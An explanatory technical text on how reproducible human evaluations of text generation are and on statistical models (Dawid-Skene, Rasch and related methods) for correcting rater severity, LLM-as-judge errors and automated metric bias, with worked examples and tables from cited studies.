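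For two runs, CV* is very nearly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean, because the two corrections together multiply the result by about 1.41, which offsets the division by √2. In the 2025 overview, values up to about 10 count as good, values from 10 to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. These bands are based on what earlier repetitions achieved, so scores with a "good" CV* may still be too imprecise for a particular decision.

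CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. If raters find errors in 16% of a system's texts in one run and 57% in the next, CV* is 112. If the same results are reported as the percentage of texts without errors, 84% and 43%, CV* is 64. Qualities scored by counting rare faults will therefore tend to look less reproducible.

The project computes correlations between the original and repeated scores for a set of systems. It compares conclusions using P, the share of system pairs that come out in the same order in both runs. P ignores the size of the differences. In one experiment from the 2025 round, raters ranked summaries from two systems, and the average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 (lower is better). One repetition gave 1.27 and 1.33, and another gave 1.49 and 1.46. The last result is close to a tie, but its P is 0, a complete failure to reproduce the original, because the two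 systems changed order.

Labs also compare the conclusions of the original and repeated studies. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank fact-checking explanations for 40 inputs by how well they covered the important points. Their results differed slightly from the original but supported its main conclusions. With a second lab's repetition included, the experiment's mean CV* is 28, near the top of the medium band.

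### Original and repeated scores

Three experiments from the 2025 round had very different outcomes. Hosking and Lapata asked crowdworkers which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the input. A system scores 100 if it always wins and −100 if it always loses. Yao and colleagues had five people rate the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. August and colleagues had two people check definitions of scientific terms for errors. The score below is the share of definitions in which both found an error.

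| Experiment | System | Original | Run again | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and Lapata, meaning (two repetitions) | VAE | 58 | 57 and 57 | 0.5 |
| | Separator | −6 | −3 and 1 | 4.7 |
| | Latent BoW | −12 | −9 and −13 | 3.1 |
| | DiPS | −39 | −46 and −45 | 8.2 |
| Yao and colleagues, readability | Their system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.1 |
| | Baseline | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.9 |
| | Ground truth | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.5 |
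| August and colleagues, definitions with errors | SVM | 16% | 57% | 112.0 |
| | GeDi | 33% | 51% | 42.7 |
| | DExperts | 67% | 54% | 21.4 |

Two labs with 120 raters each repeated the paraphrase evaluation, and both ranked the four systems in the same order as the original study. If the new scores had been random, the chance of both labs matching that order would have been 1 in 576.

For readability, the systems ranked in the same order in both runs, but the scores were 0.57 to 0.94 points lower in the second. Both runs therefore give the same answer on whether the new system beats the baseline, but they might give different answers on whether its questions are good enough to give to children. The matching order is weaker evidence here, because random scores for three systems would produce the same order one time in six.

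The result for scientific definitions was not reproduced. SVM had by far the fewest errors in the original study and the most in the repetition, although the two raters within each study agreed fairly well. Their rate of agreement can be calculated because the overview also reports how often *at least one* rater found an error. The original pair agreed on 78–81% of the definitions, depending on the system, and the new pair on 73–79%. If the raters in each pair were about equally strict, kappa was roughly 0.60 for the original pair and 0.47 for the new one.

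To see which run was more typical, the organisers had language models do the same task. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, in the same order as the original study. The organisers think this makes the original more likely to be right. Their inference is reasonable, but the evidence is not strong, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models can agree with one another more than with people.

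Another repetition failed mostly because of one system. Reif and colleagues had people rate how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. A system called Paraphrase came first with about 90 points in the original study and last with 46 in the repetition. Six of the 15 system pairs kept their order. Of the nine pairs that changed order, five involved Paraphrase, and the other four were between systems that scored within 1.5 points of each other in the original study.

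The overview lists 26 experiments that were repeated at least once across the 2023–2025 rounds. By its bands, reproducibility was good for eight, medium for 13 and poor for five. The list omits one of the worst results, which came from repeating an experiment where people rated the overall quality of news headlines. Belz reports a mean CV* of 45 for that repetition, which exactly reversed the order of the three systems.

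The earlier rounds reproduced system rankings less well. Belz and colleagues looked at six repetitions from 2020 to 2022. Five of them compared system rankings, and none of those reproduced the original order for every quality raters scored, although the order did hold for a few individual qualities.

### Why the scores differ

Repeating a human evaluation changes the raters, the date, the lab and usually some details of the procedure, and the difference between the two results reflects all of these changes together. Agreement between raters within one study can't measure their effect, because those raters were recruited in the same way, saw the same form, and had their answers processed by the same code. If any of these shared conditions had an unusual effect, it probably affected all of the raters.

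A single repetition can't show which change caused a gap. The lower readability scores could come from stricter raters. If raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the gap between two panels of five has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, even if nothing else changes. The scores could also be lower because the new lab interpreted "readability" differently.

Belz's team had planned to separate some of these causes. In the first round, two labs would have repeated each experiment with only the raters changed. Later rounds would also have changed the number of raters and the difficulty of the task. Too few usable studies were left for that design.

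In the headline study, the lab that got the reversed order for overall quality also repeated the ratings of how socially acceptable the headlines were. Those scores were much closer to the original, with a mean CV* of 10, and two of the three system pairs kept their order. A general problem with the lab would probably have affected both sets of ratings, so the difference more likely comes from the question, the rating scale or chance.

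Comparisons across studies give some hints about causes. Experiments with more raters and fewer answer options tend to have lower CV* values. The average is 16 when raters compare systems and 23 when they score each text separately. Part of this difference is built into the format. When one paraphrase wins, another loses, so a strict panel can't lower every system's score, as one may have done for readability. The experiments also differ in many other ways, and 26 are too few to separate the effects.

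The choice of studies may also bias these results. *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (Reiter, 2023) suggests that authors who answer questions about their work probably care more about it than those who don't. If so, the typical published evaluation is less reproducible than these results indicate. However, the $2,000 limit excluded expensive evaluations, which may have had more raters and more stable scores. Repeating a random sample of studies would avoid both problems, but it would require most authors to answer questions about their work.

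## Statistical models of human and AI raters

Suppose two systems write equally good summaries, and two raters score them from 1 to 5. One rater is lenient and averages 4, while the other averages 3. The lenient rater scores 70% of system A's summaries and 30% of system B's. A's average is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3, or 3.7, and B's is 3.3. A leads by 0.4 points although the systems are equally good. Rating more summaries in the same proportions would only make the false lead look more certain.

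A team can prevent this without a statistical model by giving each rater half of each system's summaries, which puts both averages at 3.5. If it has already collected the ratings, it can compare the systems within each rater. The lenient rater gave both systems 4 and the strict rater gave both 3, so the difference is zero. A regression with one term per system and one per rater does the same for larger groups.

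If a lenient rater scores all of system A's summaries and a strict rater scores all of system B's, no calculation can separate the systems' quality from the raters' leniency. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, therefore put good study design first. They suggest three to five raters per text, with enough overlap in the texts they score to connect all the raters.

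The regression treats leniency as a fixed number of points. Raters also differ in which mistakes they make and in how they use a scale, and those differences need a more detailed model.

### A hidden label and a table of errors

In the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Every rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each possible rating for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, the table comes down to two numbers: how often the rater flags hallucinated summaries, and how often the rater flags clean ones. The probability of the ratings that item i received is

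P(ratings of i) = Σₖ πₖ × Πᵣ θᵣ(k, yᵢᵣ)

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and yᵢᵣ is rater r's rating of item i. θᵣ(k, yᵢᵣ), taken from r's table, is the probability that r gives that rating when the true label is k. The product is over raters, and the sum is over possible labels. Multiplying the results for all items gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole dataset for a given set of tables.

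If the team knew the true labels, it could fill in the tables by counting. If it knew the tables, it could work out the probable labels. It knows neither, so the estimation alternates between them:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each label.
2. Fill in each rater's table by counting the rater's answers to items with each label. An item with a 70% chance of being a hallucination counts as 0.7 of one.
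3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 20% of summaries contain a hallucination, and three raters have these tables:

| Rater | Flags hallucinated summaries | Flags clean summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | 95% | 5% |
| Emil | 60% | 30% |
| Frida | 60% | 30% |

Dina passes a summary that Emil and Frida both flag. The probability that a summary is hallucinated and gets these ratings is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.0036. The probability that it is clean and gets them is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.0684. The chance that this summary is hallucinated is 0.0036 / 0.0720, or 5%, although two of the three raters flagged it. Overall, the majority vote is wrong for 12.6% of summaries, and the model's most likely label is wrong for 5%.

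That calculation used the true tables, but the ratings alone are enough to recover them. With 1,000 summaries in exactly these proportions, the majority vote gives the disputed summary a starting probability of 100% of being a hallucination. The probability drops to 58% after one round and 46% after two, and further rounds bring it down towards 5%. It falls because Dina's ratings covary three times as strongly with Emil's or Frida's as theirs do with each other. If the raters err independently, this means Dina's ratings follow the truth most closely.

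The method needs at least three raters. Two raters answering a yes-or-no question produce four combinations of answers, which give three free proportions, but the model has five unknowns. Three raters give seven free proportions and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two raters, both language models. It starts the estimation from 400 human labels and uses a prior that favours accurate raters. With two raters, the estimates depend partly on that starting point and prior, so errors in the 400 labels could affect the final estimates.

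The likelihood also stays the same if "hallucinated" and "clean" are swapped throughout. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves this by picking the naming that agrees better with the majority vote, which works unless most raters do worse than chance. It also uses the model's uncertainty about each label to find verdicts that are likely to be wrong. In the example, a summary that only Dina flags has a 61% chance of being hallucinated, so it would be worth checking by hand.

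Error tables leave out how hard an item is, so they give Dina the same chance of missing an invented client as of missing a subtle change of emphasis. GLAD, a later model that Camuffo and colleagues describe, sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when b is 1, but only 55% of the time when b is 0.1. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add terms for how easily an item can be guessed and how well it separates good raters from bad ones. They argue that Dawid and Skene's model fails to reproduce how real ratings are distributed.

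### Severity, difficulty and thresholds

Dawid and Skene's tables also ignore the order of a rating scale. On a five-point scale each table has 20 free probabilities, and nothing in the model says that 4 lies between 3 and 5. Item response theory, which grew up around school testing, makes use of that order. Its most common model for raters is the *many-facet Rasch model*:

log(P(category k) / P(category k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

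θ is the item's score, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's severity, and τₖ the threshold between the two categories. The left side is the log-odds of the higher category rather than the one below it.

Suppose a summary's score is 1, the question's difficulty is 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the log-odds are 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For a strict rater with severity 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two ratings are equally likely.

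The difference between these raters is one unit for every summary and every question, because subtracting one equation from the other cancels θ and δ. Comparing two raters therefore doesn't depend on which texts they read. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, gives this property as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. Another is that the sum of an item's ratings contains all the information they provide about its score, provided the same raters answered the same questions about every item.

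Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI data in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on four seven-point scales. T5 had the highest average score of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change for one of these two models to severe raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale.

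They call this a proof of concept, and there are reasons to doubt the new order. They fitted a separate model for each source, because a joint model could not be estimated, and they describe no anchor that would put the 19 results on one scale. Without an anchor, a score of zero can mean something different for each source. They also report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read. In such a design severity largely cancels out of the plain averages, so correcting for it shouldn't change the order much. (The figures leave it unclear how complete those sets were, since 639 articles with 19 summaries each would need over 12,000 ratings and the data contain 6,312.)

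### Nine language models on a human scale

Language models can be the raters in either kind of statistical model. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used Rasch models to compare nine language models with human raters. They started from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. The questions range from whether a comment is negative to whether it calls for violence or genocide. A comment's score is its place on a scale of hatefulness, so a severe rater here is one who is reluctant to call comments hateful.

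Sachdeva and Boudol had the language models rate 5,990 of the comments and built a scale from those answers alone. This scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a rank correlation of 0.916), so it may be enough for a team that only wants to sort comments from least to most hateful.

The models drew the line for hateful comments in different places, which matters to a team that wants to count them. On 70 comments that more than 200 people each had rated, all nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they flagged comments more readily. This tendency varied by question. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, every model flagged more readily than its overall severity implied, but on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models mostly flagged comments less readily. For example, about 88% of both people and models called a comment describing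 violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of people also saw a call for genocide in it, compared with one of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally.

The models also used the answer categories irregularly. A comment should have to be more hateful to receive "strongly agree" than "agree", so the thresholds should rise from one category to the next. The thresholds did not rise this way for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, although the models agreed well with one another on violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). Raters can agree very well by all jumping from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", in which case the answers in between add little information.

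This fault also occurs with human raters. For the human scale, the answers to the same three questions had already been merged into two categories each. Thresholds can come out in the wrong order simply because few answers fall in a middle category, so the fault doesn't prove that raters confuse "agree" with "strongly agree". Merging categories is an easy fix, and a team that only needs a yes or no loses nothing by it.

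Agreement among the models was also a poor guide to their agreement with people. On the direct hate-speech question, the models' alpha was 0.861, the second highest of the ten questions, but their average weighted kappa with the median human answer was 0.700, the lowest of the ten.

Severity also depends on the prompt. Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, made most models less likely to flag text, and the change was significant for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%. Asking each question separately lowered MiniMax M2.5's severity by 0.63 units, slightly more than the largest effect of reversing the order. A correction estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

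The models' severity also varied with the target of a comment. Relative to their overall severity, all nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These results come from one corpus, with one answer per model to each comment, and the leniency may not carry over to other tasks. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on essay scoring, reports that one language model was about as severe overall as the human expert.

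### If there is no single truth

Chloe, from the earlier example, reads "faithful to the meeting" as "somebody said it" and flags every inference. Dawid and Skene's model counts those flags as false alarms, however consistent they are, because its likelihood has no term for a different reading of the definition. In the Rasch model the flags raise Chloe's severity, but neither model can show that her reading is reasonable.

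Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a framework with room for this. They split the variation in labels into four parts:

- item difficulty, which affects everybody
- rater bias, a person's stable tendency across items
- situational noise, such as fatigue or distraction
- individual truth, a person's own stable view of the right answer for a particular item

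To separate individual truth from error, Chew and colleagues used a dataset called VariErr, in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. Two months later the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told whose it was. Their verdicts varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total |
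|---|---|---|
| How strict the reviewer is in general | 1.16 | 49% |
| Which item it is | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pair of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their own criterion doesn't support this. Under individual truths, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, and both are much smaller. Reviewer strictness accounts for the largest part of the variance, but a strict reviewer may agree with everyone else on the right answer and only want a better explanation. In four of the 16 pairs, people also reviewed their own labels. If people accept their own reasoning more readily, that alone would create some variation between pairs.

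Four reviewers are also too few to measure how much reviewers differ in strictness. The standard deviation was 1.08, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 4.

Another of their results is better evidence for individual readings. Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, partly because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. But people were less likely to reject their own labels on those items than on others (an odds ratio of 0.68). If the original labels had been slips, people would probably have rejected them more often.

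An evaluator who suspects that raters interpret the texts in different ways can model those interpretations directly. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups raters who give similar answers and gives each text a separate racism score for each group. It forms the groups from the ratings rather than from age or country, which is an advantage because those traits explained little in D3code. However, the raters in a group could share a misunderstanding as easily as a point of view, so someone still has to read the texts that the groups rate differently.

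### How many ratings the models need

A model that estimates each rater's errors has more unknowns than an average, so it can do worse when ratings are scarce. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, provide one test. Their method uses the same error tables as Dawid and Skene, but keeps the probabilities instead of picking the most likely label. A summary with a 5% chance of being hallucinated adds 0.05 to its system's count, not 0. Bonagiri and colleagues compared the methods on simulated ratings, where they knew the true quality of each system. This is the typical error in a system's score, calculated from their mean squared errors, in points out of 100:

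| Setting | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 5 labels per item | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 9 labels per item | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 40% of raters adversarial | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Dawid and Skene's model did best in every setting, and its advantage was largest when many raters were bad. STABLEVAL did worse than the majority vote with three labels per item, a common number in practice, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it consistently improves on the majority vote.

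Keeping the uncertainty made the scores less accurate, probably because STABLEVAL uses one overall rate for all systems when it calculates the probabilities. Suppose system A hallucinates in 10% of summaries and system B in 30%, and Dina, Emil and Frida rate equal numbers from each. The overall rate is 20%, which pulls doubtful summaries from both systems towards the middle. Averaging the probabilities gives about 12% for A and 28% for B, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Picking the most likely label gives 14% and 32%, a gap of 18, while the majority vote gives a gap of 14. A team that wants to compare systems should therefore estimate a separate rate for each one, which would remove the distortion.

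The choice of method mattered much less for rankings. Even when 40% of raters were adversarial, the majority vote had a ranking accuracy of 98.8%. On MT-Bench, where 65 people judged answers from six chatbots, STABLEVAL and the majority vote produced the same order. STABLEVAL's rankings changed less when Bonagiri and colleagues left out some of the raters, with an average standard deviation of 0.20 ranks compared with 0.26. Two of the other datasets contained only two systems each, and no method reversed them. In the last dataset, two experts rated 39 medical summaries. STABLEVAL's rankings were the least stable there, which is unsurprising because two raters are too few to determine the error tables. Stability alone is also a weak goal, since ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

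Simulated ratings usually follow the assumptions of the model being tested. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, instead compared methods on real ratings from language-model judges, using human ratings as the reference. AGORA is an item response model that estimates each judge's thresholds and how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. It also uses the correlation between qualities, so that a summary's coherence ratings can inform the estimate of its relevance. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and tested each panel on 50 items and on the full datasets. These are the average rank correlations with human ratings:

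| Method | Summaries: 50 items | All 1,600 | Dialogue: 50 items | All 360 | Translation: 50 items | All 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Mean without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

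Dawid and Skene's model did worse than the plain mean on all three datasets with 50 items, but better on all three with all the items. On a five-point scale, the model has 20 free probabilities per judge for each quality. With five judges, it must estimate 100 probabilities, and 50 items supply only 250 ratings. AGORA has five parameters per judge instead of 20, and it beat the mean both with 50 items and with all of them.

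But AGORA's gains over the mean are small, at most 0.027, and there is a much simpler alternative. Leaving out the judge that agrees least with the others gave about three-quarters of AGORA's improvement on summaries and did slightly better than AGORA on 50 translations. A team with five judges could try that rule before fitting any model.

The number of ratings per person also matters, especially when the fault is rare. If 6% of summaries contain hallucinations, a rater who reads 100 summaries sees only about six that do, so any estimate of the share the rater catches is very rough. A rater's severity is easier to estimate because every rating contributes to the estimate. If a rater's scores vary by one point around what the summaries deserve, 20 ratings are enough to estimate the rater's average severity to within about 0.2 points.

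### Raters who make the same mistakes

Both kinds of model assume that raters err independently once the item's true label or score is fixed. Suppose Frida copies Emil's answers. The two now agree on every summary, and the model that best fits the ratings has both making no errors. It classifies every summary Emil flags as a hallucination with certainty, so the estimated hallucination rate is 36% instead of 20%. Dina, who is by far the best of the three, appears to catch only 35% of hallucinations. The majority vote also gives a rate of 36%, but it doesn't estimate the raters' accuracy, so it doesn't make the only good rater look unreliable.

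Many language-model judges share training data and prompts, so they can make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that adding more judges may not help. In one case, every judge is right more often than not, but on some items the judges shift together toward the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence and mislabels a fixed share of items however many judges there are. In another example, with three judges, such a method gives the wrong label a probability near 1 even though it uses each judge's exact error rates.

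Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges, which can differ between the two labels. With six judges, this adds 30 parameters to the 13 in Dawid and Skene's model. Balasubramanian's team reports better results than older methods on relevance, toxicity and summaries. Their proofs show how badly the independence assumption can fail, but don't establish how often it does. *CARE* (2026) instead separates true quality from influences that several judges share. In Ahn's comparison, CARE was no better than the mean with 50 items and slightly better with the full datasets, so it too seems to need a lot of data.

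Ahn also looked at panels that included two judges from the same family, such as GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B. AGORA still beat the mean in 96% of them. This supports choosing AGORA over the mean, but it doesn't show that AGORA's scores were free of shared errors, because those errors affect the mean too.

None of these methods can detect an error that every judge makes, such as flagging "14 March" when the team wants it to pass. Finding such errors requires labels from outside the panel, usually from people.

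### When the data do not fit the Rasch model

Statisticians usually change a model that doesn't fit the data. Researchers in the Rasch tradition, including Sachdeva and Boudol, instead treat a poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the construct.

The argument for this strictness is that a more flexible model gives up the simple comparison between raters. Suppose each rater has a separate sensitivity, which multiplies the item's score, θ. For a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and another with 2, the log-odds of a higher category might be θ and 2θ. The second rater is then more lenient on good texts, where θ is positive, and more severe on bad ones, where θ is negative, so which rater is more severe depends on the text.

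Real raters do seem to differ in sensitivity, though. When Ahn forced all judges to have the same sensitivity, the correlation with human ratings fell by 0.004 to 0.015, depending on the dataset. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists other assumptions that often fail. Standard models assume, for example, that a rater's severity stays constant from one text to the next and that the order of the texts doesn't matter. A rater who gets stricter as the day goes on violates both assumptions. The paper relaxes them instead of rejecting data that violate them, but showing each rater the texts in random order would keep most of that drift from favouring one system.

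The hate-speech ratings don't fit the simple Rasch model either. When Sachdeva and Boudol let each language model's severity vary by question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were significant, and when they let it vary by target group, 82 of 126 were. They used the adjustments to find where the language models differed from people. This was better than dropping the questions that fit badly, because without the questions on violence and genocide the scale would no longer cover the worst comments.

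Strictness is therefore most useful in a pilot study, when a team can still reword questions, merge categories and retrain raters. After the evaluation, removing raters or questions to improve the fit can exclude a legitimate reading of the definition or a serious fault from the results. Good fit is also limited evidence that the ratings are valid. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and AI raters of summaries, then checks the prediction errors and whether the scores distinguish the summaries reliably, but raters who all reward length would pass both checks.

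Once the data are collected, a team can fit both the strict and the flexible model and check whether the ranking of the systems changes. If it does, the team should read the summaries responsible for the change before deciding which model to report.

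## Statistical models that correct an automated judge

A team can estimate how often an automated judge is wrong by having people rate some of the texts it scored, and then correct its scores on the rest. This method treats the human ratings as correct, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected scores.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

In the model of von Däniken and colleagues, every output is either good or bad, and a judge accepts or rejects it. Let α be the share of a system's outputs that are good, r the probability that the judge accepts a good one, and s the probability that it rejects a bad one. The accepted outputs are the good ones that the judge recognises plus the bad ones that it misses:

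share accepted = α × r + (1 − α) × (1 − s)

Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (share accepted + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, in which case the ratings carry no information about quality.

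Suppose a judge accepts 780 of 1,000 outputs, and that it accepts 90% of good outputs (r = 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (s = 0.7). The corrected share of good outputs is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 80%. With 800 good outputs and 200 bad ones, the judge would accept 720 of the good and 60 of the bad, which adds up to the 780 observed.

The estimate moves by only two points, because the judge's mistakes nearly cancel out: it rejects 80 good outputs and accepts 60 bad ones. The uncertainty changes much more:

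| What the team uses | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's acceptance rate, uncorrected | 78% | 2.6 |
| Corrected, with r and s known exactly | 80% | 4.3 |
| Corrected, with r and s estimated from 200 human-rated outputs | 80% | 8.9 |
| The 200 human ratings alone | 80% | 5.5 |
| Human ratings and corrected judge combined | 80% | 4.7 |

The margin grows from 2.6 to 4.3 because the formula divides by 0.6, which magnifies chance variation. It grows further because the team has to estimate r and s from the 200 human-rated outputs. If 160 of those are good, only 40 bad ones are left for estimating s.

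Von Däniken and colleagues describe this uncertainty with a *Beta distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a rate between 0 and 1. If the judge rejected 28 of the 40 bad outputs, then with a flat prior, s has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.54 and 0.82. The corrected share would be 73% at the lower end of that range and 83% at the upper end. The model averages over all plausible values of r and s instead of using the single most likely pair. It also keeps α between 0 and 1, whereas the formula alone would have given a share of −8% if the judge had accepted only 25% of the outputs.

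### Combining human and automated ratings

In this example, the corrected judge gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human ratings used to correct it. A team that used those ratings only to calibrate the judge would therefore get a less precise estimate than a team that used the ratings alone.

The model therefore uses the human ratings twice, to estimate the judge's error rates and to estimate α directly. The posterior distribution from the human ratings becomes the prior for the judge's ratings. The resulting estimate is approximately a weighted average, with 72% of the weight on the human estimate and 28% on the corrected judge, and has a margin of 4.7 points. The team would need about 280 human ratings to get the same margin without a judge, so the 1,000 automated ratings replace about 80 human ones. An unlimited number of automated ratings would replace about 100.

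The 2022 paper opens with a more attractive offer. With a judge that is right 70% of the time, it says, 2,500 human ratings and 10,000 automated ones can detect a difference of 2 points between two systems, which would otherwise take 5,000 human ratings. But that calculation treats r and s as known exactly. Tables in the appendix estimate them from the same human ratings, and most of the saving disappears. These are the smallest differences that would be significant, in points, for systems with about 60% good outputs:

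| Judge | 100 human ratings, 10,000 automated | 2,500 human, 10,000 automated | 2,500 human, 100,000 automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Right 70% of the time | 12.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Right 90% of the time | 8.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Right 99% of the time | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

An automated judge has to be right about 90% of the time before it can replace half of 5,000 human ratings. If it is right only 70% of the time, even 100,000 automated ratings barely help.

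The metrics available in 2022 were worse than that. On English–German translation, von Däniken and colleagues estimated that BleuRT, a trained metric, was right about 60% of the time, and BLEU, which counts matching phrases, about 52%. With 527 human ratings per system, two of the three pairs of systems they compared differed significantly. With 100 human ratings, none did, even after adding 1,000 ratings from either metric. In a chatbot test, 10,000 ratings from a metric called USR raised the probability that one chatbot was better than another from 88.2% to 88.9%.

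The group has continued this work in ZHAW's *Unified Model for Evaluation of Text Generation Systems (UniVal)*, a three-year project that began in January 2024 with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and a budget of 297,279 Swiss francs. Deriu and Cieliebak introduce the project with a comparison of how often ChatGPT and Falcon-180B, an open language model, hallucinate in summaries. In this comparison, the evaluators can afford 50 human ratings per system and add 1,000 from GPT-4.

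The model can use those 1,000 ratings, but they improve the estimates only modestly. If 10% of the summaries contain hallucinations, the 50 human ratings include about five hallucinated summaries. If GPT-4 flags four of those five, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. If GPT-4 catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of clean summaries, combining the ratings reduces the margin of error for each system from about 8 percentage points to about 6. ChatGPT and Falcon would still have to differ by about 9 points for the evaluators to tell them apart.

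### Preferences between two systems

Many evaluations ask which of two outputs is better instead of whether one output is good. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* extends the model to this case. A comparison has three possible results, so the two error rates become a table with three rows and three columns. This made-up table describes a metric that leans towards system A:

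| What people say | Metric prefers A | Metric calls a draw | Metric prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Draw | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B is better | 40% | 0% | 60% |

If people prefer A's output for 40% of inputs, B's for 50%, and neither for 10%, B is the better system. But a metric that scores A higher on 70% of the inputs where people prefer A, 50% of the ties, and 40% of the inputs where people prefer B will score A higher on 0.4 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.5 × 40%, or 53%, of all inputs. The summarisation data in the paper have 11,000 inputs, enough for A's lead to be highly significant in an ordinary significance test.

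A *Dirichlet distribution* for each row assigns probabilities to possible sets of shares that add up to 100%, as the Beta distribution did for possible values of a single rate. If people preferred A's output for 40 inputs, and the metric agreed on 28 of them and chose B on 12, the best estimates for the first row are 67% for A, 2% for a draw and 30% for B. The draw gets 2% instead of zero because the flat prior counts as one extra observation of each result. A fourth Dirichlet distribution describes how often people would prefer A, prefer B, or see no difference.

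The evaluation protocol uses this model to decide how many human ratings each pair of systems needs:

1. The metric compares the two systems' outputs on every input, for every pair of systems.
2. People rate a small batch of inputs for each undecided pair.
3. The model estimates the pair's error table from the inputs that people and the metric both rated, and uses it to interpret the metric's other ratings.
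4. A computer draws many samples from the posterior distribution. If A's win rate is higher than B's in more than 97.5% of them, A is the better system. If it is higher in fewer than 2.5%, B is. Otherwise the pair stays undecided.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every pair is decided or the budget runs out.

Deriu and his co-authors tested this on chatbots, news summaries and English–German translations. They compared its verdict on each pair of systems with the verdict of a significance test on all the available human ratings:

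| | Chatbots | Summaries (relevance) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected metrics: same verdict as people | 47% | 55% | 52% |
| Uncorrected metrics: opposite winner | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Uncorrected metrics: a winner where people found none | 33% | 23% | 31% |
| Protocol with a metric: same verdict | 87–93% | 90–93% | 65% |
| Protocol without a metric: same verdict | 93% | 96% | 65% |
| Human ratings used, with a metric | 49–53% | 39–42% | 33–34% |
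| Human ratings used, without a metric | 59% | 43% | 34% |

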